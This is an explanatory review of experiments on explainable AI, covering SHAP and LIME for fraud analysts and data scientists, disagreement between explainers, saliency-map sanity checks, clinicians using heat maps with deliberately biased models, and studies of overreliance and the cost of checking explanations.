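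The two experiments conflict less about the value of explanations than their summaries suggest. Neither found that analysts were significantly more accurate with a score and an explanation than with a score alone. Their results differ on the effect of the score itself, which reduced accuracy in the first experiment and increased it in the second.

The share of fraud probably accounts for part of this. In the first experiment, the analysts approved more than three quarters of the payments when they had only the score. That is reasonable in their normal work, where few payments are fraudulent. But when half are fraudulent, approving three quarters of all payments means being wrong about at least a quarter of them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial balance conflicted with what the analysts had learned to expect.

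Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every payment in the second experiment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than in any of the results in the table. But if fraudulent and honest payments were equally large, she would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any of those results.

Interviews after the second experiment help explain the slower decisions. One analyst said explanations could point to data worth examining. Another ignored explanations that made no sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read them carefully and checked them against the data. Amarasinghe and colleagues concluded that the explanations mostly gave the analysts more to read.

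Three people are too few to show how analysts in general would react, although they were the retailer's whole team. The order of the conditions is also a problem, because SHAP was the first explainer the analysts saw and the fake explanations came last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. They also got no feedback on their decisions, which they would get at work, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was useful. All the payments came from the range of scores where the model was uncertain. Explanations might help more for payments the model scores confidently, but the retailer doesn't need analysts to review those.

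The analysts asked, among other things, to see how accurate an explanation had been for earlier payments. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly suggested showing users how well LIME's surrogate fits, but neither experiment tested their suggestion.

### Data scientists who misread the charts

Explanations might be more useful to the people who build models, since they know more about the mathematics and have more time. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. Each of the 11 received a dataset, a finished model and a tool for examining the model. Five used SHAP, and the other six used an interpretable model with charts that show the effect of each feature.

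The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, based on American census data from 1994. The researchers had planted faults that data scientists often encounter. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at age 38. Only four of the 11 participants identified the problem, even though the researchers asked directly about the relationship between age and income.

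Three participants noticed that two features contained the same information about education, which makes each look less important than it is. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. Participants did much better when asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work today. Ten out of 11 recognised the problem, although they could do so with little help from a chart.

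Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, although everyone had received a tutorial. Some trusted a tool because it was publicly available. Participants tended to favour deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers had shown them manipulated, nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists did this less often.

The group with the interpretable model also misused its charts, so these problems were not specific to SHAP, and readers can misunderstand even a faithful explanation. The tools helped some participants find some faults, but the 11 sessions had no comparison group without a tool, so we cannot tell how many faults participants would have found without one.

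### When explainers disagree

A data scientist who doubts one explanation can run another explanation program on the same case. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 said they almost always did this, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed.

The interviewees did not mind if the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. They cared whether both programs listed the same top features, ranked them in the same order and showed their effects in the same direction. One interviewee had seen two explanations of a refused loan in which a bankruptcy counted in favour of the refusal in one and against it in the other.

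Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (features in both lists) ÷ (length of each list)

Jesus and colleagues had made the same calculation for the explanations in their fraud experiment, each of which listed six features. SHAP and TreeInterpreter agreed on 53% of the features, LIME and SHAP on 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter on 23.5%. An analyst who switched from LIME to TreeInterpreter would have seen four or five new features out of six for the same model and payment. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, while TreeInterpreter used 107. A single feature appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations.

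Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers across four datasets and a range of models, and found that the explainers often disagreed. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite explainer, or did not know what to do.

Different measures of a feature's effect can disagree and all be correct, because they measure different things. In the payment example, SHAP gives the foreign card 0.35, LIME gives it 0.40, and removing it cuts the score by 0.50. These differences are harmless only if readers know what each program measures, and Kaur and colleagues' results suggest that many do not. Opposite signs are harder to defend, because most people would take a sign to show whether the feature made the refusal more or less likely.

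*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the decision system itself so that explainers disagree less about it. The developer can choose how much disagreement to allow. This would spare users some confusion, but two explanations can agree and both be misleading. The method also requires changing the decision system to suit the explanation module, which a company can't do if it bought its fraud model from someone else.

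Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest developer can build a model so that perturbation-based explainers, such as LIME and SHAP, misreport how it makes decisions.

### What attributions cannot answer

The wrongly recorded card illustrates a general limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, covers every method that, like SHAP, produces attributions that add up to the change in the score, and for which the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the attributions for each model. The paper proves that, if the models can be complex enough, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the case.

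Suppose two fraud models look only at the amount of a payment. Both give a $200 payment a fraud score of 0.70, and both average 0.30 across all payments. SHAP must attribute the whole 0.40 difference to the amount in both cases. But near $200, the first model's score might rise with the amount while the second's falls. Reducing the payment to $190 would then lower the first model's score and raise the second's. Someone who sees only "amount: +0.40" cannot tell which model produced it, so she can only guess how a small change would affect the score.

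Bilodeau and colleagues concede that any summary of a model will fit more than one model. Their stronger result is that the attribution alone may leave every answer to a question about nearby cases possible. A real analyst also knows a good deal about fraud, and would expect larger payments to be riskier. But then her answer relies on that knowledge, and the model may not behave as she expects.

An experiment in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) suggests that ordinary readers make this mistake. John-Mathews asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them credit. One group of 100 received no explanation, and another 100 saw the points table of a simple model. The other two groups received explanations of a neural network, one as Shapley attributions and the other as counterfactuals. Everyone then answered six questions,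 two of each of three kinds. The table shows the average number of correct answers for each kind, out of two.

| Explanation | Did a feature count for or against you? | Which change would help? | What would happen in a different case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Points table | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Shapley attributions | 1.52 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

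People with Shapley attributions were the best at saying whether a feature had counted for or against them, which is what attributions show. They were hardly better than people with no explanation at choosing a change that would help, but they felt significantly more able to do so. In one of these questions, asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. Most people would probably guess the opposite, and they can't learn otherwise from an attribution for the size of the loan.

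The experiment also provides some of the evidence that the case for counterfactuals lacked. Counterfactuals helped readers choose a change, though less than the points table did. Readers given counterfactuals did worse on questions about other cases than readers given no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew readers' attention to the two features they could change and away from everything else. The size of these effects is uncertain because the experiment used only one refusal and two questions of each kind.

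### Replies from defenders

One response to the impossibility results is to give attributions to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues thought, because ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple models with a single group of correlated features. But it also proves a positive result for group attributions. In the payment example, the group "foreign card at night" would receive the full 0.60, which is how much the score would fall if both features were removed. The analyst still could not tell what would happen if only one of them changed. If she can rerun the model, she can change that feature and see the result without an attribution.

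The best argument for LIME and SHAP may be that they help developers find things to investigate. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was right 94% of the time on test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a quirk of the data and would probably have failed on other data. A developer who suspects this can check the training data, so the explanation is useful even if its numbers are imprecise. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other tests.

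There is also some evidence that professionals make better decisions with a system that includes SHAP. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery. They did better with a model's risk estimate and a SHAP explanation than with their own judgement alone. However, nobody tested them with the risk estimate alone, and in the fraud experiments the score accounted for all the significant gains.

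*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) justifies Shapley values by their clear principles and by "at least some evidence" of their usefulness. The paper extends them to decisions by language models, treating parts of the input text as features. This is harder because a language model can give different answers to the same text. Suppose it scores the foreign card alone at 0.30 the first time and 0.34 the second. SHAP uses this score twice, once to calculate what the foreign card adds and once to calculate what the night-time purchase adds afterwards. If it uses a different value each time, the attributions no longer sum exactly to 0.60.

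Naudot and colleagues make the attributions add up again by storing the first answer and reusing it. The attributions then account exactly for one set of answers, but another run could produce a different set. The number of calls to the language model also doubles with each additional feature. They tested a method that needs less computation because it uses only a few neighbouring features at a time, and proved that it no longer guarantees that the attributions will add up.

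SHAP again made little difference in the most recent test, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), which used a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity consumption. Two language models, standing in for human readers, judged whether the error in each forecast was small, medium, large or very large. They were right 35.8% of the time without SHAP values and 38.3% with them, not a significant difference, and turning the values into prose did not help either. People might respond differently. SHAP was also poorly suited to the task, because its attributions show how a model arrived at a forecast and contain no direct information about whether the forecast is right. The fraud analysts had the same difficulty. They wanted to know whether a payment was fraudulent, but SHAP could only show them why the model rated it suspicious.

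## Heat maps and clinicians' diagnoses

An explanation for a fraud analyst can list features the analyst recognises, such as "foreign card". A program that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays takes as input the brightness of tens of thousands of pixels, and a list of the most influential ones would mean nothing to a doctor. Explanation modules for images therefore colour the image itself, producing a *heat map*, or saliency map, that is brightest where the image had the most effect on the diagnosis.

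### How a module makes a heat map

The simplest heat map shows the *gradient*, the rate at which the decision system's score changes as one pixel changes. For pixel i of an image x with score S, this is ∂S/∂xᵢ. If making a pixel 0.01 brighter raises the pneumonia score by 0.002, its gradient is 0.2. The module calculates the gradient for every pixel and gives the largest values the brightest colours, often regardless of sign.

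A gradient measures only how tiny changes to an image affect the score, so it can miss the most important parts of it. Suppose two cloudy patches in the lungs each add 1 to the pneumonia score, but the score cannot go above 1. If both patches are fully visible, making either one slightly fainter leaves the score at 1. Both gradients are zero, so the heat map is dark at both patches even though they produced the score.

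Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several methods that try to improve on the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the heat maps of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients deals with the problem of the two patches. It starts from a baseline image x̄, such as a black one, turns it gradually into the real image, and adds up the gradients along the way:

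(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, each patch's gradient is 1 until the score reaches its ceiling halfway along the path, and 0 after that. Each patch therefore gets 0.5, and the two shares add up to the full score.

*Grad-CAM*, the most common method in medical studies, works with a late layer of the neural network instead of the pixels. Such a layer contains many *feature maps*, coarse grids that record how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. The module makes the heat map in three steps:

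1. For each feature map, calculate the gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to every cell in the grid. The average is the map's weight.
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
3. Replace negative values with zero, and stretch the grid to the size of the image.

Here is a network with only two feature maps, each dividing an X-ray into quarters:

| Part of the X-ray | Map A (weight 0.5) | Map B (weight −0.2) | Weighted sum | Heat map |
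|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | **2.0** |
| Upper right | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 1 | 3 | −0.1 | 0 |

The doctor sees one bright quarter. She does not see that the patterns on the right counted against the diagnosis, because step 3 removed them. Real grids are finer, but a network that takes 224 by 224 pixel images may end with a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, so Grad-CAM produces soft blobs rather than outlines.

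### What a bright region means

A bright region shows where the score was sensitive to the image, but not what the network detected there. In the example, map A might respond to cloudy lung tissue or to a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays, and the heat map would look the same either way. Rudin, who argues for interpretable models, has complained that saliency maps show only where the network is looking.

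A heat map can highlight a sensible region even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, a network can respond to the correct part of the lung and still misclassify fluid from heart failure as pneumonia.

Doctors can misjudge how well they have understood these images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 27 ophthalmologists who saw six types of model output. Their actual understanding varied a good deal between types and often differed from what they thought they had understood.

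### The randomisation test

A heat map that neatly outlines the lungs will look convincing even if it has nothing to do with the diagnosis. Adebayo and colleagues devised a test for this. They replaced a trained network's weights, which store what it has learned, with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input. By the end, the network could no longer recognise anything, so a heat map that still looked the same could not have been showing how the trained network worked.

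The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their heat maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, did too.

When the researchers tested Integrated Gradients on a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable in the heat map after they had randomised several layers. However, the pattern of positive and negative values lost almost all resemblance to the original as soon as they randomised the top layers. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture shows through regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at heat maps is a poor way to judge them. They point out that an edge detector, which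 traces outlines without using a network, produces images very like some of these explanations.

They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant. If a heat map of a CT scan stays the same after the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

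*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) made the test look less decisive by finding that its result depends on the images and the task. The experiments used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good heat map should highlight a different object for each network. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. When a picture has only one object, perhaps any network, trained or not, responds to its outline, which would make a sound method appear to fail.

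*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that heat maps from methods that leave the gradients unmodified change when the network's weights are randomised, but found that the result of this check depends on how one randomises them. The paper suggests that random weights make the network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. Some of the change in a heat map that counts as a pass may therefore be noise.

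Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heat maps changed a great deal under randomisation, and takes this as a sign that they highlight what the model relies on. That conclusion is too strong, because passing the test rules out one serious fault, but nobody knows what the correct heat map for an ordinary photograph would be.

### Clinicians and a biased model

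In an experiment published in JAMA in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model. Regulators had some hope that they would. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration wants developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

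The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see explanations with the model's predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. Everyone read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray for each. They judged separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Two cases had no prediction from a model, six had one, and the last had advice from an imaginary colleague.

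Some predictions came from a standard model that was reasonably accurate, and others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted the bones, where low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. The researchers considered this obvious and expected clinicians to notice it and disregard the prediction.

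| Prediction | Heat map | Correct diagnoses | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | No | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model | Yes | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | No | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model | Yes | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased models worsened clinicians' diagnoses far more than the standard model improved them, and the heat maps prevented little of this harm. Clinicians recovered 2.2 points when given an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the standard model, heat maps appeared to help even less, by 1.5 points. The biased models mostly misled clinicians into diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

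These figures show that the heat maps did not restore diagnostic accuracy, but not why. Some clinicians may not have noticed that the bones were highlighted, and others may have assumed that the computer had found something there. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased by patient demographics.

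An online survey also differs from work on a hospital ward, because nobody's health depended on the answers. The participants were practicing clinicians and fairly young, with a median age of 34, and the researchers acknowledged that other clinicians might understand such explanations better. But an editorial in the same journal predicted that the usual time pressure of hospital work would make errors of this kind worse.

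### Clinical studies from 2025 and 2026

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, separated the effect of the heat map from the effect of the model's diagnosis. They asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to look for injuries and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants judged the images unaided, then with a heat map, and finally with the model's answer and its percentage confidence. The model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

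| Cases | Unaided | With heat map | With the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The heat map made no difference to accuracy overall and significantly reduced it when the patient had an abnormality. This would be expected if a bright region shows only where the network was sensitive. The participants saw the heat map before they knew the model's answer, so they could not tell whether the model had classed a bright wrist as fractured or healthy. The plain answer helped them more, although it also made them more likely to repeat the model's mistakes. The order never varied, and more than 40% of participants used a mobile phone, which may help explain why even the unaided results were close to guessing.

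Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported a positive one. Some of these studies gave clinicians a prediction and an explanation together, so the count is hard to compare with the less favorable Michigan result. In one such study, 35 neurosurgeons interpreted brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and SmoothGrad heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not significant, so almost all the benefit came from the prediction.

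In the review's only real-time hospital trial, 45 physicians in an emergency department were given a model with Grad-CAM heat maps. They did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was very accurate.

Most of the evidence is weak. About two-thirds of the 51 studies involved ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Researchers usually asked whether clinicians understood or trusted the explanations, and about three-quarters of the studies that measured either reported an improvement. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that they did, both using designs made for that purpose, such as one that presented contrasting explanations. Two others found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong predictions.

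*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports the most striking positive result. Three radiologists read 912 images without heat maps and then again with Grad-CAM heat maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 mistakes to one, and they read about 25% faster. But no group read the images twice without heat maps, so some of the gain in speed and accuracy could come from having seen the images before.

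### The dispute over explanations in medicine

Two papers from 2021 argued against explanation modules in medicine. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in The Lancet Digital Health, called current methods a "false hope" and argued that hospitals should rely on thorough validation, which tests how well a model performs on real patients. Babic and colleagues, in Science, called the explanations "fool's gold" and argued that the modules produce made-up rationalisations for a black box, which give doctors a false sense of understanding.

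Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that the modules only approximate how a model works, but argue that an approximation can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and patients trust doctors whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a diagnosis. On this view, explanations can help clinicians predict a system's behaviour, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions to others.

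The charge of rationalisation fits some methods better than others. Hatherley and colleagues mention the 2018 randomisation test as apparent support for the critics, because it found reassuring explanations for untrained networks. Guided Backpropagation did produce such explanations, but Grad-CAM passed the test. In the Michigan experiment, the heat map highlighted the bones because the model did respond to signs of age. Clinicians still followed the model even though the explanation was about as faithful as a heat map can be, so a more faithful module would not have solved that problem.

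The same experiment gives little support to the fear that heat maps falsely reassure clinicians. With the biased models, clinicians were slightly more accurate when they saw an explanation than when they did not, whereas their accuracy should have been lower if heat maps had made them more trusting. The biased predictions misled them even without an explanation. One study in Ud Din and colleagues' review reports that clinicians accepted 86% of predictions that the researchers had chosen because they were wrong, but that percentage does not show how many they would have accepted without an explanation.

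The best evidence in favour of heat maps is a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists who looked for lung lesions with a model and a heat map were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who had only the model. They were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This result is hard to dismiss because the experiment, unlike the CT study, compared predictions with a heat map to predictions alone.

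This result may differ from the Michigan result because the tasks were different. A lesion is in a particular place, so a radiologist can check whether the highlighted region contains one. Heart failure and COPD affect much of the chest, and a clinician has to weigh the X-ray against the patient's history and blood tests, so a heat map over the lungs is little help in diagnosing them. The readers' experience may also explain the difference, since radiologists interpret X-rays all day. No experiment has yet separated these two explanations by giving both tasks to both groups.

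The claim that heat maps help clinicians predict what a model will do has less support. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved such predictions, but its participants were not clinicians reading medical images. The gradient measures how the score would change if a pixel were slightly brighter, but a doctor wants to know what the model would conclude if the patient were younger or had less fluid in her lungs.

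Explanations have a better record of finding errors when researchers use them to examine a model before doctors rely on it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Closer examination showed that a visit from a priest was one of its strongest predictors. The model might be accurate in one hospital and fail in another where priests visit more often. The paper also describes researchers using saliency maps to investigate models that diagnosed COVID-19 from X-rays. Researchers have time to compare many cases, whereas a clinician sees one patient's heat map and has to decide on a treatment.

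Validation could have caught the problem in the Michigan experiment without asking clinicians to interpret anything. A hospital that compared the model's errors in patients over and under 80 would have found far too many false pneumonia diagnoses in the older group. Rainey and colleagues' model also looked good until someone tested it on images from a real hospital. But a hospital has to know which groups to compare, and few people would think to compare patients a priest had visited with those he had not. An explanation can suggest what to test.

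The two sides disagree less about justification than they appear to. Hatherley and colleagues concede that a heat map cannot show that a diagnosis is correct. They suggest combining heat maps with information about how developers built the system, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. A doctor who has to defend a decision would probably find that information more useful than the heat map, and much of it comes from the validation that the critics want.

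Validation doesn't settle what to do with predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tried hiding them. In a new experiment with 259 clinicians, participants facing difficult cases chose the right treatment 62% of the time without a model, but 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the loss. The test favoured this approach because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which no hospital could do.

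The message also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. They left significantly more conditions untreated than with no model, which in acute respiratory failure may be more dangerous than unnecessary treatment. Some may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although everyone in that group had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

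## Experiments on how much explanation people can use

A clinician who makes a mistake when using a heat map may have misread the map, the patient or both, and researchers can rarely tell which from an experiment with real cases. To measure only the effort of reading an explanation, they need a task in which nobody has expertise, such as choosing a meal for an alien.

### Rules about aliens

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, told participants that a machine-learning system had studied some aliens and learned what each one liked to eat. A second version of the experiment used medicines for alien illnesses, so that the decision would feel more serious. Participants saw the system's explanation as a list of rules like these:

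- calm, or nodding and sunny → spices, or vegetables and grains
- rainy and grumpy → dairy or fruit

According to the first rule, an alien that is calm, or that is nodding on a sunny day, wants either spices or a meal with both vegetables and grains. A dictionary on the screen listed the foods in each group, so participants didn't need to know, for example, that rice is a grain.

Participants did three tasks with such lists. Take a grumpy alien that is nodding on a sunny day:

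- **Predict.** Which meal would the system recommend? The first rule applies, so carrots with rice would be correct.
- **Verify.** Is milk with bread a correct recommendation? It isn't, because the meal has no spices or vegetables.
- **Judge a changed input.** If it were raining instead, would that answer change? It would, because the second rule would apply and milk is a dairy product.

The researchers wrote the rules by hand and varied them in three ways. They changed the length of the list, from two lines to ten, and the number of foods in each result, as well as how often the same condition appeared. They also introduced new concepts, combinations of conditions that recur in several rules. In some lists they named and defined each concept at the top, and in others they wrote out the full combination every time.

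Of 900 people recruited online, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis. The table shows how much each change added to the time they took to answer correctly.

| Change to the list | Recipes | Medicines | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s | In one version |
| One more term in each result | +1.6 s | +2.4 s | In one version |
| One more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s | In both |
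| Concepts written out, not named | −7.9 s | −13.0 s | In both |
| One more repetition of a condition | +0.9 s | +1.9 s | In neither |

Adding a new concept slowed readers about as much as adding five or six lines. Naming the concepts made the lists look tidier but slowed people down, perhaps because they had to look up the definition and then find the rule that used it. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They also note that repeated conditions hardly mattered here, although designers of rule lists have worked to avoid them.

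None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so participants could take longer when a list was hard. In pilot tests, time limits greatly reduced accuracy. A reader in a hurry, such as a fraud analyst with a minute per payment, would therefore probably make more mistakes instead of taking longer. The results may also not apply to bank applicants, because the analysis left out everyone who could not do the practice questions, and a bank cannot choose its applicants this way.

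Participants mostly rated tasks as more difficult when the tasks took them longer. But they were paid workers who earned more per hour if they finished sooner, which gave them a reason to dislike slow tasks that may not apply to other readers.

The type of question made a large difference. Predicting was the fastest task. Judging a changed input, the task that matters most to a refused loan applicant, led to more mistakes. In the experiments on length, it also took up to 21 seconds longer, and people rated it about one point harder on a five-point scale. It probably requires working through the rules twice.

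### Apartment prices with a visible model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

The simplest version of the model used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. Another version used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw these amounts and others saw only the resulting price, but everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded price, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

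In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow them more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

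The last two apartments tested whether participants would correct the model's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model priced it $700,000 higher than an apartment of the same size with one bathroom. Participants who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, produced the same result.

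This is a problem for using simulatability as a sign that an explanation works. The visible model was a perfectly faithful explanation because it was the model itself, and people could predict its output. They still failed to notice that $350,000 for a third bathroom makes little sense in a one-bedroom apartment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment. Participants may also have stuck to their guess of the model's price, which would have been too high if they had simulated the model well. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. Seeing the model's workings no longer made them worse at correcting it, but did not make them better.

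In the fourth experiment, participants did not have to guess the model's predictions. Half of them saw a warning in red that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with a visible model again corrected it less when there was no warning, but the difference between the groups was no longer significant when there was one.

The one-sentence warning about the case helped people more than a full view of the model. This result is consistent with information overload but does not prove it. The warning included a request to take the unusual layout into account, so it may have worked as a hint that the model was wrong.

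Visible workings did help the researchers themselves, who designed the traps by reading the model and noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms. They had time to study it and were looking for faults, whereas the participants had to price one apartment after another. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the workings of the eight-feature model made the largest errors, both in guessing the model's predictions and in estimating ordinary prices.

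### Explanations that increase agreement

Many earlier experiments had found that people decide better when a system's decisions come with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that this improvement appeared only when the system alone was more accurate than either the person alone or the two together. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a person 70%. Anything that makes the person agree with the system more often will raise her accuracy, even if it gives her no understanding of the decisions.

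Bansal and colleagues therefore used systems about as accurate as the participants, on three datasets. In this setup, people gain nothing by always agreeing with the system, and a team can beat both its members only if the person accepts the system's correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. The teams were more accurate than people or systems working alone, but explanations did not make them any more accurate. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

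One way to reduce overreliance on automated advice is a *cognitive forcing function*, an interface feature that makes people think before they accept the advice, for instance by making them wait for it. Buçinca and colleagues tested several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did. But participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would tend to pick one that people perform worse with.

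The benefit also went mainly to people with a high *need for cognition*, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. According to a later summary in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), the forcing functions made people reject correct advice more often, along with wrong advice.

### The cost of checking

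Vasconcelos and colleagues doubted that overreliance is simply a flaw in human thinking. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking a system's answer against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously, and accept the answer when checking isn't worth it. For example, people rarely send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss without reading it.

They describe this comparison in words, but a simple formula makes it more exact. Let V be what a correct answer is worth to the reader, and p the probability that the system is right. Let T be the effort of doing the task herself, and C the effort of checking the system's answer with the explanation, both in the same unit as V. If working through the task or the explanation always leads to the right answer, her three options are worth:

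- accept the answer unchecked: p × V
- do the task alone: V − T
- check the answer with the explanation: V − C

She gains by checking only if C is less than (1 − p) × V, which is the value of the errors she would otherwise accept. Without an explanation, she will do the work only if T is below the same limit. An explanation can therefore reduce overreliance only when:

C < (1 − p) × V < T

If a correct answer is worth 50 cents to her and the system is right 80% of the time, the limit is 10 cents. Three cases show what follows:

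| Case | Doing the task (T) | Checking (C) | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 4 cents | 3 cents | Does the task | Checks |
| Hard task, clear explanation | 30 cents | 5 cents | Accepts | Checks |
| Hard task, difficult explanation | 30 cents | 25 cents | Accepts | Accepts |

The explanation prevents errors only in the second case. In the first, she would have caught them anyway. In the third, checking costs less than doing the task but still more than it is worth. If a correct answer were worth $2, the limit would be 40 cents, and she would do even the hard task without an explanation.

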